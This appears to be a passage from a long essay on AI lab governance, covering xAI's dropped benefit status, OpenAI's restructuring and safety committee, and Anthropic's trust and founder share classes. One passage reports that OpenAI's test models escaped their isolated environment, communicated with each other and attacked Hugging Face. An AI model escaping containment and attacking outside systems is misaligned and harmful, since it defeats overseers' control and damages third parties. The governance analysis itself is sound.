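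A signal is informative if an insincere founder has more to lose by sending it than a sincere one. For example, a founder who plans to ignore safety should be reluctant to let safety-minded outsiders dismiss her. She gives up much less by adopting benefit status, since she can usually keep her votes and her job, and almost nobody can sue her for neglecting the public. Weiss similarly argues that start-ups that only gesture at public-spirited governance can get much of the reputational benefit while avoiding many of the drawbacks.

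xAI provides some evidence for the advertising explanation. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. It never published the expected reports, according to Dailymotion's summary of a CNBC story. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that uncovered the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity.

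xAI also kept its reputation as a benefit corporation after giving up the legal duty that came with the status. It was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had ended the status. Fortune described it the same way that month, as did the Future of Life Institute in July, and the law professors Fan and Nguyen analyse the status as if it were still in force. These oversights suggest that a company can keep signalling benefit status with very little effort after dropping it.

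Other details fit that explanation less well. The Information reported on the status eight months after xAI adopted it, which is a long delay if the aim was publicity. Musk's lawyer also appears not to have known that the status had ended, so the false claims in court may have been careless.

Sacrifices that founders made out of public view would help distinguish conviction from advertising. A founder who cared about the legal form might sell shares at a lower price to keep it, or produce careful impact reports that hardly anyone reads. She would also refuse an investor's private offer of better terms for dropping it. A founder who wanted good publicity would be more likely to promote the form heavily and later abandon it without an announcement. But publicity alone doesn't disprove conviction, because a sincere founder would also want safety-minded researchers to know about the lab's structure.

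### Whether the forms change decisions

Fan and Nguyen conclude that the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have many shortcomings, even though concern about safety motivated all three. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors but can't overrule individual decisions. Fan and Nguyen expect directors to guess what the trustees want and adjust to it informally, which outsiders would find hard to observe. At xAI, Musk was the only director, so he alone judged whether he was meeting the company's duty to the public. Fan and Nguyen also describe conflicts of interest between his companies. He diverted AI chips reserved for his car company, Tesla, to xAI and the social network X, and in March 2025 xAI bought X, with Musk on both sides of the deal.

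xAI had dropped its benefit status ten months before the purchase of X, so the purchase can't show that the status failed to restrain Musk. Fan and Nguyen chose three labs that had unusual structures, so their case studies can't show whether safety missions lead to such structures. A test would also need labs with a similar mission and an ordinary structure. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law so that every AI start-up must have a board committee on AI safety, a remedy that doesn't depend on founders' ideals.

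Weiss doubts that special structures protect the public much even in principle, partly because formal authority can give a board little power if it depends on someone else's money or computing power. In Weiss's example, a start-up has a well-meaning outside board and one investor. Its product's value to society may be positive or negative, and a safety feature would increase that value by 10. The investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, the value to society is 0. The table shows the result for society in three cases, and its last column adds a comparison that is not in Weiss's example.

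| Value of the product without the feature | Outside board, no threat | Outside board, under threat | Board that always obeys the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, even directors who care only about the public will give in, because a less safe product worth 5 is better than bankruptcy. A board that gives in to an investor may therefore still be sincere. Weiss concludes that one should ask not only who holds the votes but also which of the people a start-up depends on is hardest to replace.

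Outside directors may also know too little about the technology, which founders have usually worked on for years and directors see only at board meetings. A suspicious director may block a feature that the founders correctly say is safe. Weiss thinks this matters most when the difficulty is technical, such as judging whether an AI system that controls missiles could escape human control. Outsiders would be at less of a disadvantage with a music recommendation system, where the hard part is judging its effect on culture.

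Labs can also limit how much investors earn, as OpenAI once did by capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A cap has little effect on an investor who wants something other than a return on shares. Corporate investors often want early access to technology or a customer for their cloud services. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. Deals that involved corporate investors provided 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups between January and mid-October 2023.

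A cap on returns can give an investor a reason to oppose safety spending. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and an investor who owns half of it can receive at most $50 million. A new safety feature has an equal chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million. On average, the company gains $5 million. Without the cap, the investor would receive $60 million or $45 million, an average gain of $2.5 million. With it, she would receive $50 million or $45 million, an average loss of $2.5 million. She therefore has a financial reason to vote against a feature that is good for both the company and the public.

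Weiss argues that founders can get most of what they want from an ordinary corporation. Courts would rarely penalise its directors for spending on safety, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein also argue. Investors can agree in advance not to bring certain lawsuits, and venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because other founders would then avoid them. A charter can give a chosen shareholder a veto over particular decisions, and since 2024 Delaware law has explicitly let companies grant such vetoes by contract. If Weiss is right, legal form is a poor measure of founders' ideals. Some of the 92 ordinary start-ups in The Information's count could have strong protections in private agreements, while a PBC might have none.

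### In defence of special forms

Weiss's example is a weaker objection to outside boards than it first appears, because it compares a board under threat with the same board without the threat. A more useful comparison is with a board that does whatever the investor wants, shown in the table's last column. The outside board does better in the first two rows, because it would rather close the company than release something harmful. It does no better in the third, where the product is beneficial even without the feature. An outside board that sometimes gives in can therefore still prevent the worst releases, if it can recognise them.

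Ordinary corporate law also mostly protects directors who already want to be careful, without obliging their successors to be. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, argued that OpenAI's old structure placed its mission above all commercial interests, whereas a PBC would by default have no enforceable duty to do so. Weiss replies that shareholders with vetoes could enforce a mission in an ordinary company. But the veto holder would have to care about the mission, and would then be the kind of outside guardian whose usefulness Weiss questions. Weiss also concedes that profit-minded shareholders might challenge such vetoes in court and that no court has yet ruled on the point, though the challenges would probably fail.

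Weiss accepts that special structures can work under favourable conditions, such as when a lab doesn't depend heavily on one investor and its outside directors are unusually competent. Investors also seem to think the structures can affect what a lab does. According to a Reuters report that Weiss cites, OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on the company changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years. Investors would have had little reason to insist on this if they had thought the old structure would never cost them anything.

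## OpenAI: one mission under changing structures

OpenAI began as a charity, but in 2024 its investors wanted it to remove its cap on profits. It has always said that it exists to make powerful AI benefit everyone, while its need for money has grown from millions of dollars to more than $100 billion in a single funding round. If its mission determined its governance, the governance should have changed little since 2015, whereas if dependence on capital did, control should have moved towards investors whenever the lab needed much more money.

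OpenAI also reworded its mission, most of its directors left in 2023, and its competitors grew stronger. But two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, still run the lab, so comparing OpenAI over time is less confounded than comparing labs with different leaders.

### How much the mission changed

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, under which the lab's technology was to "benefit the public" and OpenAI would seek to make it open source "when applicable". Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, points to stricter wording in the 2015 version, in which OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to advancing safe AI research.

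The better-known version of OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, doesn't mention open source. In 2023, OpenAI's mission statement still described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The lab's next tax filing left out "safely", among other changes, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

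But a tax filing doesn't change a charity's legal purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that kept the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's duties changed, and somewhat better evidence of what it wanted to emphasise.

OpenAI's central aim has lasted partly because a charity, a capped-profit company and a listed corporation can all claim to benefit humanity. The phrase about financial return was more specific, but OpenAI was still using it in the year that Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The mission statement did not show how much the lab depended on Microsoft.

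The OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping this promise would be very expensive. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later required OpenAI's business to adopt the Charter. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, so it isn't legally binding.

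### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders explained at the time why they chose a nonprofit. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman suggested that Google should not develop powerful AI and that a nonprofit would be a better place to do it. In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". In 2017, Altman still said that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for shareholders' benefit.

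The lab relied on donations at first, including $38 million from Musk, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). The founders soon looked for more money, and Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that they considered many options, including a cryptocurrency. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, and Musk left the board that year.

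The refusal suggests that the remaining founders would not accept funding on just any terms. It doesn't show that they wanted outside oversight, since turning Musk down also kept them in control of the lab.

In 2019 OpenAI, which expected to need billions of dollars, created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. Altman said that the lab had tried and failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and that it wanted "some of the benefits of capitalism", but not too much. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024.

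The nonprofit's board still controlled all of OpenAI, and Microsoft got no seat on it. Any profits above the investors' cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was 100 times the investment, so Microsoft could earn up to $100 billion on its first $1 billion, and the cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit would decide what to do with any AGI.

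On paper, OpenAI's growing need for capital had changed who could profit from the lab but not who ran it. That counts against a simple version of the capital dependence argument, in which whoever supplies the money gets voting control.

### Formal and real power in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had about as much legal independence as a board can have. No shareholder could vote them out, and they had no duty to earn a profit. They dismissed Altman that November, and one of them later said they were trying to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

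Fried and Reiter recount that Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and that 700 of the 770 threatened to leave. Microsoft also supplied the lab's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Investors were meanwhile pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing their own stakes at zero. The board took Altman back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Their replacements came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

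Nobody had the legal power to force this outcome. The directors could have kept Altman out, but they would have been running a nearly empty company. They were in much the same position as the outside board in Weiss's example, which gives in because the alternative is closure.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the episode through the influence of superstakeholders, in this case Microsoft and the employees paid in shares. The argument runs roughly as follows:

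1. An AI start-up needs scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power, but it has too little cash to pay for them. Banks are reluctant to lend to such an uncertain business.
2. It therefore pays partly in equity.
3. Equity changes what the recipients want. An employee on a fixed salary or a supplier owed a fixed sum mainly wants the company to stay stable. Someone with equity stands to gain a great deal from a risky strategy that succeeds.
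4. An ordinary shareholder can want the same thing but can't stop the research. Key employees and a cloud provider can.

If this is right, OpenAI protected its board from a fairly minor threat and made a more serious one worse. The chapter calls the result "amoral drift", Hart and Zingales's term for a similar process in listed companies.

The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. About 91% of them threatened to leave, but the chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about their motives. They may have trusted Altman or thought the board had acted recklessly. They probably had very different amounts of equity, so knowing whether those with little equity were less willing to sign would help separate the motives.

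The chapter also suggests some remedies. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, though someone would have to measure safety, and some dangers might appear long after the shares had paid out. The lab could also borrow on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission, and use the money to pay employees in cash. It would need lenders who care enough about the mission to accept a lower return.

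The crisis is good evidence that control over staff and computing power can outweigh control over a board. But formal power may still have mattered. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the right to govern the business after Altman's return, and the new leadership needed permission when it tried to remove that right.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt if the lab didn't change its structure and remove the cap on profits. In December 2024 it announced that a new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that the change was needed because donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of developing AGI.

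This largely fits the argument from capital dependence. OpenAI needed a very large sum, its funders set a condition, and its leaders proposed to give up a constraint. But the reported condition concerned shares, the cap on profits and possibly board seats. OpenAI could have offered investors uncapped shares and left the nonprofit in charge, as it eventually did. Its original plan went further than investors are known to have required. They may have asked for more in private, or OpenAI's managers may have wanted to be free of a board that had once dismissed their chief executive.

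A charity can't simply give up its assets, however. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also reviewed it.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it did so after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had an interest in taking credit, and OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Musk and a public campaign that former employees had joined. Still, Latsonas reports that the attorneys general had raised the possibility of blocking the change, and the later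 agreement contains detailed obligations that were not in OpenAI's original plan.

### The rules since October 2025

The new structure gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on their profits and let the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keep part of its former authority. The table is based on a comparison of the three structures by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring but considers the outcome much better than the original plan.

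| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and can block actions on safety grounds |
| Priority of the mission over profit | In all decisions | None | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | No separate right |
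| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years |

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special type of share, called Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue most new kinds of shares that can vote for directors.

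Shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. If every share carries one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would require about 90% of the other shares, including Microsoft's. New share sales that dilute the Foundation's stake would make removal easier, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

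The PBC's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. On other matters they can balance profit against the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand precautions or stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

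The two attorneys general also secured ways to monitor the arrangement. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI must:

- publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year
- make senior managers available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year
- give at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors
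- have a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board.

The notice period gives the state time to object but not a veto. As *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out, the attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises. The Foundation's control is also not permanent, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The directors owe a duty to the mission, so the state could challenge a decision to surrender the shares.

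### Two boards with mostly the same members

A nonprofit can hardly oversee a company independently if the same people run both. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also on the PBC's board. The attorneys general required a second such director within a year. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, acknowledges that OpenAI met the deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. That left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

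The shared directors have two sets of duties, and annual training on how to separate them probably won't help much. In July 2026 OpenAI added the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards ahead of a possible stock market listing, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reported. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The PBC's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

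The Foundation now has a large financial interest of its own, with shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its right to further shares depends on the company growing quickly, and *Not For Private Gain* warns that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models sooner. The Foundation's directors thus face a version of the superstakeholder problem, because although they can't keep the money themselves, a more valuable OpenAI lets them give away much more.

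The OpenAI Foundation's wealth has not clearly given it the administrative capacity to oversee the company. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would invest at least $1 billion that year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists new heads of life sciences, AI resilience and philanthropy, along with a finance chief. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff works full time overseeing the company. The safety committee's members are part-time directors, who would struggle to check a large lab's technical work without help, though they may have support that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

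### Musk's lawsuit and the committee's record

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed and the restructuring undone. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit entity and was now trying to damage a competitor.

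On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. The attorneys general's agreement, rather than a court order, therefore remains the main legal constraint on OpenAI's structure.

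Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, which is evidence that he benefited from the changes. Self-interest and OpenAI's need for capital would both have led him to favour a for-profit structure, so the changes since 2019 can't be attributed entirely to the growing need for money.

The trial also produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This partly meets the standard Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed, that a lab should show someone has used a power to halt a model. But we don't know how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A week's delay to a minor model would be weak evidence that the committee could stop a major launch.

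It is also unclear how much the committee sees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Employees had noticed agents communicating with each other as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had to approve the tests. If the committee learned of the danger only after the attack, its right to block a release would have been of little use, because the models did the damage before release.

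### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

One sweeping argument implies that arrangements like OpenAI's can never matter much. It has four premises:

1. A lab needs enormous computing power to keep developing the most capable models.
2. Only big technology companies and very large investors can pay for it.
3. They will fund only labs that they expect to pursue as much profit as possible.
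4. A lab without their support falls behind, and a more commercial one takes its place.

By this argument, every frontier lab maximises profit, whatever its founders believe. A lab would still have reason to invest in some safety, since customers want reliable products, but it would give up safety measures that cost more than they earn and drop any governance rule that limits its profits.

OpenAI's history strongly supports the claims about cost. *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the lab raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 3,000 times what Musk had donated. Few funders can supply that much, and those few have alternatives. A technology company could back a competitor or spend the money on its own models instead of funding a partner that might refuse to release what it builds.

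The claim about funders' expectations is much weaker. The conditions on the 2024 investment support it, but Microsoft had already invested billions with capped returns and no board seat. After the restructuring, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, and the $122 billion round followed. Those investors bought into a company whose directors are all appointed by a nonprofit and must disregard shareholders' returns when deciding safety questions. Investors evidently don't insist that a company maximise profit in every decision, and can accept some risk of losing profit if the price is low enough and the likely return high enough.

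A defender of the argument could reply that investors don't expect the Foundation to use its powers, because they saw what happened in 2023 and know that most of its directors also run the company. This is plausible, but it changes the conclusion, since nonprofit control could then survive at the frontier for as long as investors considered it harmless. And if everyone expected the rule to have no effect, it would be odd for OpenAI to have tried so hard to remove it.

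The argument also needs a test that it could fail. Any precaution can look like good business in hindsight, because it protects the brand or avoids a lawsuit. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, for instance, it had commercial as well as ethical reasons. A fairer test would be a decision to hold back a very profitable model that OpenAI could legally release. If investors kept funding the lab afterwards, the argument would be much weaker.

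OpenAI's need for capital explains much of what it gave up: the cap on investors' profits, the nonprofit's reserved authority over AGI and the mission's priority in ordinary business decisions. It doesn't explain why the nonprofit still appoints the board, a power that OpenAI's leaders had proposed to end and investors had little reason to defend. The best explanation is that two state officials could challenge the restructuring because the founders had set up a charity in 2015.

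The founders' ideals therefore affected governance a decade later, through a legal commitment that their successors could not easily undo. OpenAI spent more than a year negotiating and still didn't get the structure it first proposed, whereas Musk could end xAI's benefit status without anyone noticing for a year. The outcome also depended on the attorneys general, since less determined officials might have accepted the 2024 plan.

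A stock market listing would be the next large test of the Foundation's control. It would not end that control automatically, because new public shares could carry votes for directors only if the Foundation approved. Most of the people making that decision would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

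## Anthropic: an independent trust and founder votes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter while he worked there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He and his co-founders knew OpenAI's structure first-hand but chose a different one for Anthropic. No charity controls Anthropic, so it has no equivalent of the state officials who stopped OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. In 2023 Anthropic created a trust that can choose most of its directors, which gives outsiders some power over the founders. In 2026 it created a special share that lets the founders outvote all other shareholders.

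### From start-up to listed company

Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety and founded Anthropic in February 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Founders give up little by choosing this form, so the choice is weak evidence of their ideals.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was a bigger concession. Its right to elect directors grew in stages, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the company's charter at the time, predicted that it would reach three of five seats. The trust's appointees became a majority of the seven-seat board only in 2026, and soon lost that majority when one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down in May. His departure left three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders.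 The trust's fourth seat was still empty shortly before the company went public.

Investors were meanwhile competing to fund Anthropic. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion that November. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares.

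*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the company was preparing extra votes for its founders to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The public prospectus of 26 October confirmed the plan. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November and set a price range on 10 November, keeping both the founders' votes and the trust's majority. Trading began on 19 November. The company sold $81.3 billion of shares, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

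### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five share classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | No |
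| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N shares let a large technology company own part of Anthropic without much say in how it is run. If the company sells them to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, which give the buyer votes.

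The number of votes carried by the Class F share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the votes at stake, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues 2 billion more Class A shares, the Class F share rises to about 12.05 billion votes. Founders with ordinary supervoting shares lose influence when a company keeps selling stock or when they sell their own. Neither would reduce the Class F share's percentage of the vote, which matters a lot for a company that may need to raise money repeatedly.

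### A proposal that every outsider opposes

Suppose Anthropic asks its shareholders to approve a new executive pay plan. All seven founders support it and every outside holder votes against it.

The founders also own Class A shares, which they vote individually. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the number for each founder, and together they come to about 1.7 billion, including some stock options. The Tech Portal reports a value of about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies roughly 13.3 billion shares in total. The founders therefore own about 13% of the company. If all the other shares were Class A, the result would be:

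| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class F share | 50.1% | |
| Founders' own Class A shares | about 6.4% | |
| Everyone else's Class A shares | | about 43.5% |
| Total | about 56.5% | about 43.5% |

This estimate is rough. The founders' actual share of the Class A vote is probably larger because Class N shares don't carry votes, although counting options as shares has the opposite effect. The estimate doesn't change the result, because the Class F votes are enough to win even if all Class A shares are voted the other way.

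A majority of the seven founders decides how the Class F shares vote, so four founders are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four own around 7% of the company, but they could pass the pay plan even if the other three founders and every outside investor voted against it.

For the same reason, any proposal that most of the founders oppose would fail, whether a pension fund proposed it to raise profits or to require an independent audit of Anthropic's safety tests. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

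### Electing a board of seven

If all seven board seats were up for election, outside investors could not choose any of the directors, even though they own most of the company. The trust alone fills four of the seats, using its single Class T share. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes for the other three, so its candidates would win.

When Anthropic was private, holders of its voting preferred shares could fill one board seat. The new structure removed that right and gave public investors no equivalent.

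Neither the trust nor the founders can fill the whole board, but four of the seven votes are enough for most board decisions. If the trustees decided that Amodei should go and the other three directors voted to keep him, all four of the trustees' directors would have to vote for his removal. The trustees could replace an appointee who refused. If one of their four seats were empty and the remaining directors split three to three, the motion would fail. The trustees could then fill the seat, and the founders have no vote on whom they choose.

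Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the board's lead independent director, according to a Reuters report on KSL. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, appear to owe their seats to the trust, so they don't depend on the founders' votes. As the head of Novartis, Narasimhan will know how to judge a risky product from trial data. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they will probably rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them. By contrast, a computer scientist chairs OpenAI's safety committee. There is also no testimony about the Anthropic committee's decisions comparable to what Musk's lawsuit produced about OpenAI's.

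### How the founders decide, and for how long

Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority of the founders. Its seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote, provided enough members take part. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three to three. If 70% of Class A votes go against a proposal, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion and the proposal fails. Public investors therefore have almost no influence unless the founders are evenly divided.

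The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Before then, if only three founders were left, two of them would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the votes.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders elect the three general seats, and the trust keeps the other four if its own share still exists. The founders' control then passes mostly to the trust, because no single shareholder will have a majority of the general votes. The founders can't sell the Class F share to a bidder or leave it to their children. On paper, these limits are more consistent with a belief that control should follow the mission than with a wish to build a family dynasty.

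### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power depends on both the company's public charter and the unpublished agreement that governs the trust. The trustees could be protected under only one of these documents.

Before the listing, the charter protected the trust's rights well. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing them required a large stockholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors. If the trust has appointed four of the seven, at least three of its appointees would have to agree to weaken it, and the trustees could replace any who seemed likely to.

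According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, there appear to have been two ways to reach the stockholder vote threshold by late 2025. One relied on 75% of the founders' voting shares, perhaps with other conditions, and the other required 85% of all voting power. The page is a machine-generated check of part of the charter, so it is weak evidence for the exact terms. If it is right, the founders already had an important say over the trust before they had any special share.

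The trust agreement is less reassuring. Anthropic has said that large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision it calls a failsafe. The LessWrong post points out that this doesn't match the charter, which also requires the board's support, and suggests that the failsafe may be in the trust agreement. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that seems to be the same provision or a similar one. They say it also let stockholders remove the directors the trust had appointed.

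It is unclear whether outside investors can use this override after the listing. Libnanews reports only that the Class T share has its own amendment conditions. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote probably include changes to the trust. Anthropic had little reason to give employees a separate class of votes unless it wanted their consent to something specific.

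If an override counts votes in the same way as a general shareholder vote, outside investors can never reach a majority, let alone 85%, because the founders have 50.1%. The founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%. Outside investors could overrule the trust without the founders only if a separate rule excludes the Class F share. The new share has therefore probably made the founders' consent necessary for any override, but only the detailed terms can confirm this.

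This matters more for the trust's independence than who elects the directors. If the directors elected by the trustees dismissed Amodei and most employees wanted him back, the founders and employees might be able to abolish the trust legally, instead of having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Knowing this, the trustees would probably avoid a confrontation unless they expected many employees to support them.

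### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter's main argument about mission-driven boards is that "self-appointed mission guardians" may do too much. These guardians don't answer to investors or bear the financial cost of a mistake, so nothing prevents them from taking a dramatic step that backfires. Most critics instead fear that these boards will do too little, because founders, investors and employees who own shares all press them to give way. Fried and Reiter accept that this can also happen.

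Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the possibility that a company's guardians hurt or endanger investors and also get the opposite of what they wanted. They argue that this happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales in Israel and ended up making them permanent. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company spun off its ice cream business in 2025. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman apparently in part over safety, and some of the researchers best known for caring about safety later left to start competing companies.

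Fried and Reiter consider this failure much less likely at Anthropic because the kill switch lets investors remove trustees who make extreme decisions. The threat of removal should also discourage trustees from making such decisions. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy the arrangement.

Two failures are not enough to establish how risky guardians are, and both cases are ambiguous. Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disputes privately for about two decades before their public quarrel in 2021, so the directors may have protected the brand's mission many times without outsiders noticing. It is also hard to say that OpenAI became less safe after 2023, since nobody can observe what it would have done under the old board. The researchers who left may also have made their new companies safer.

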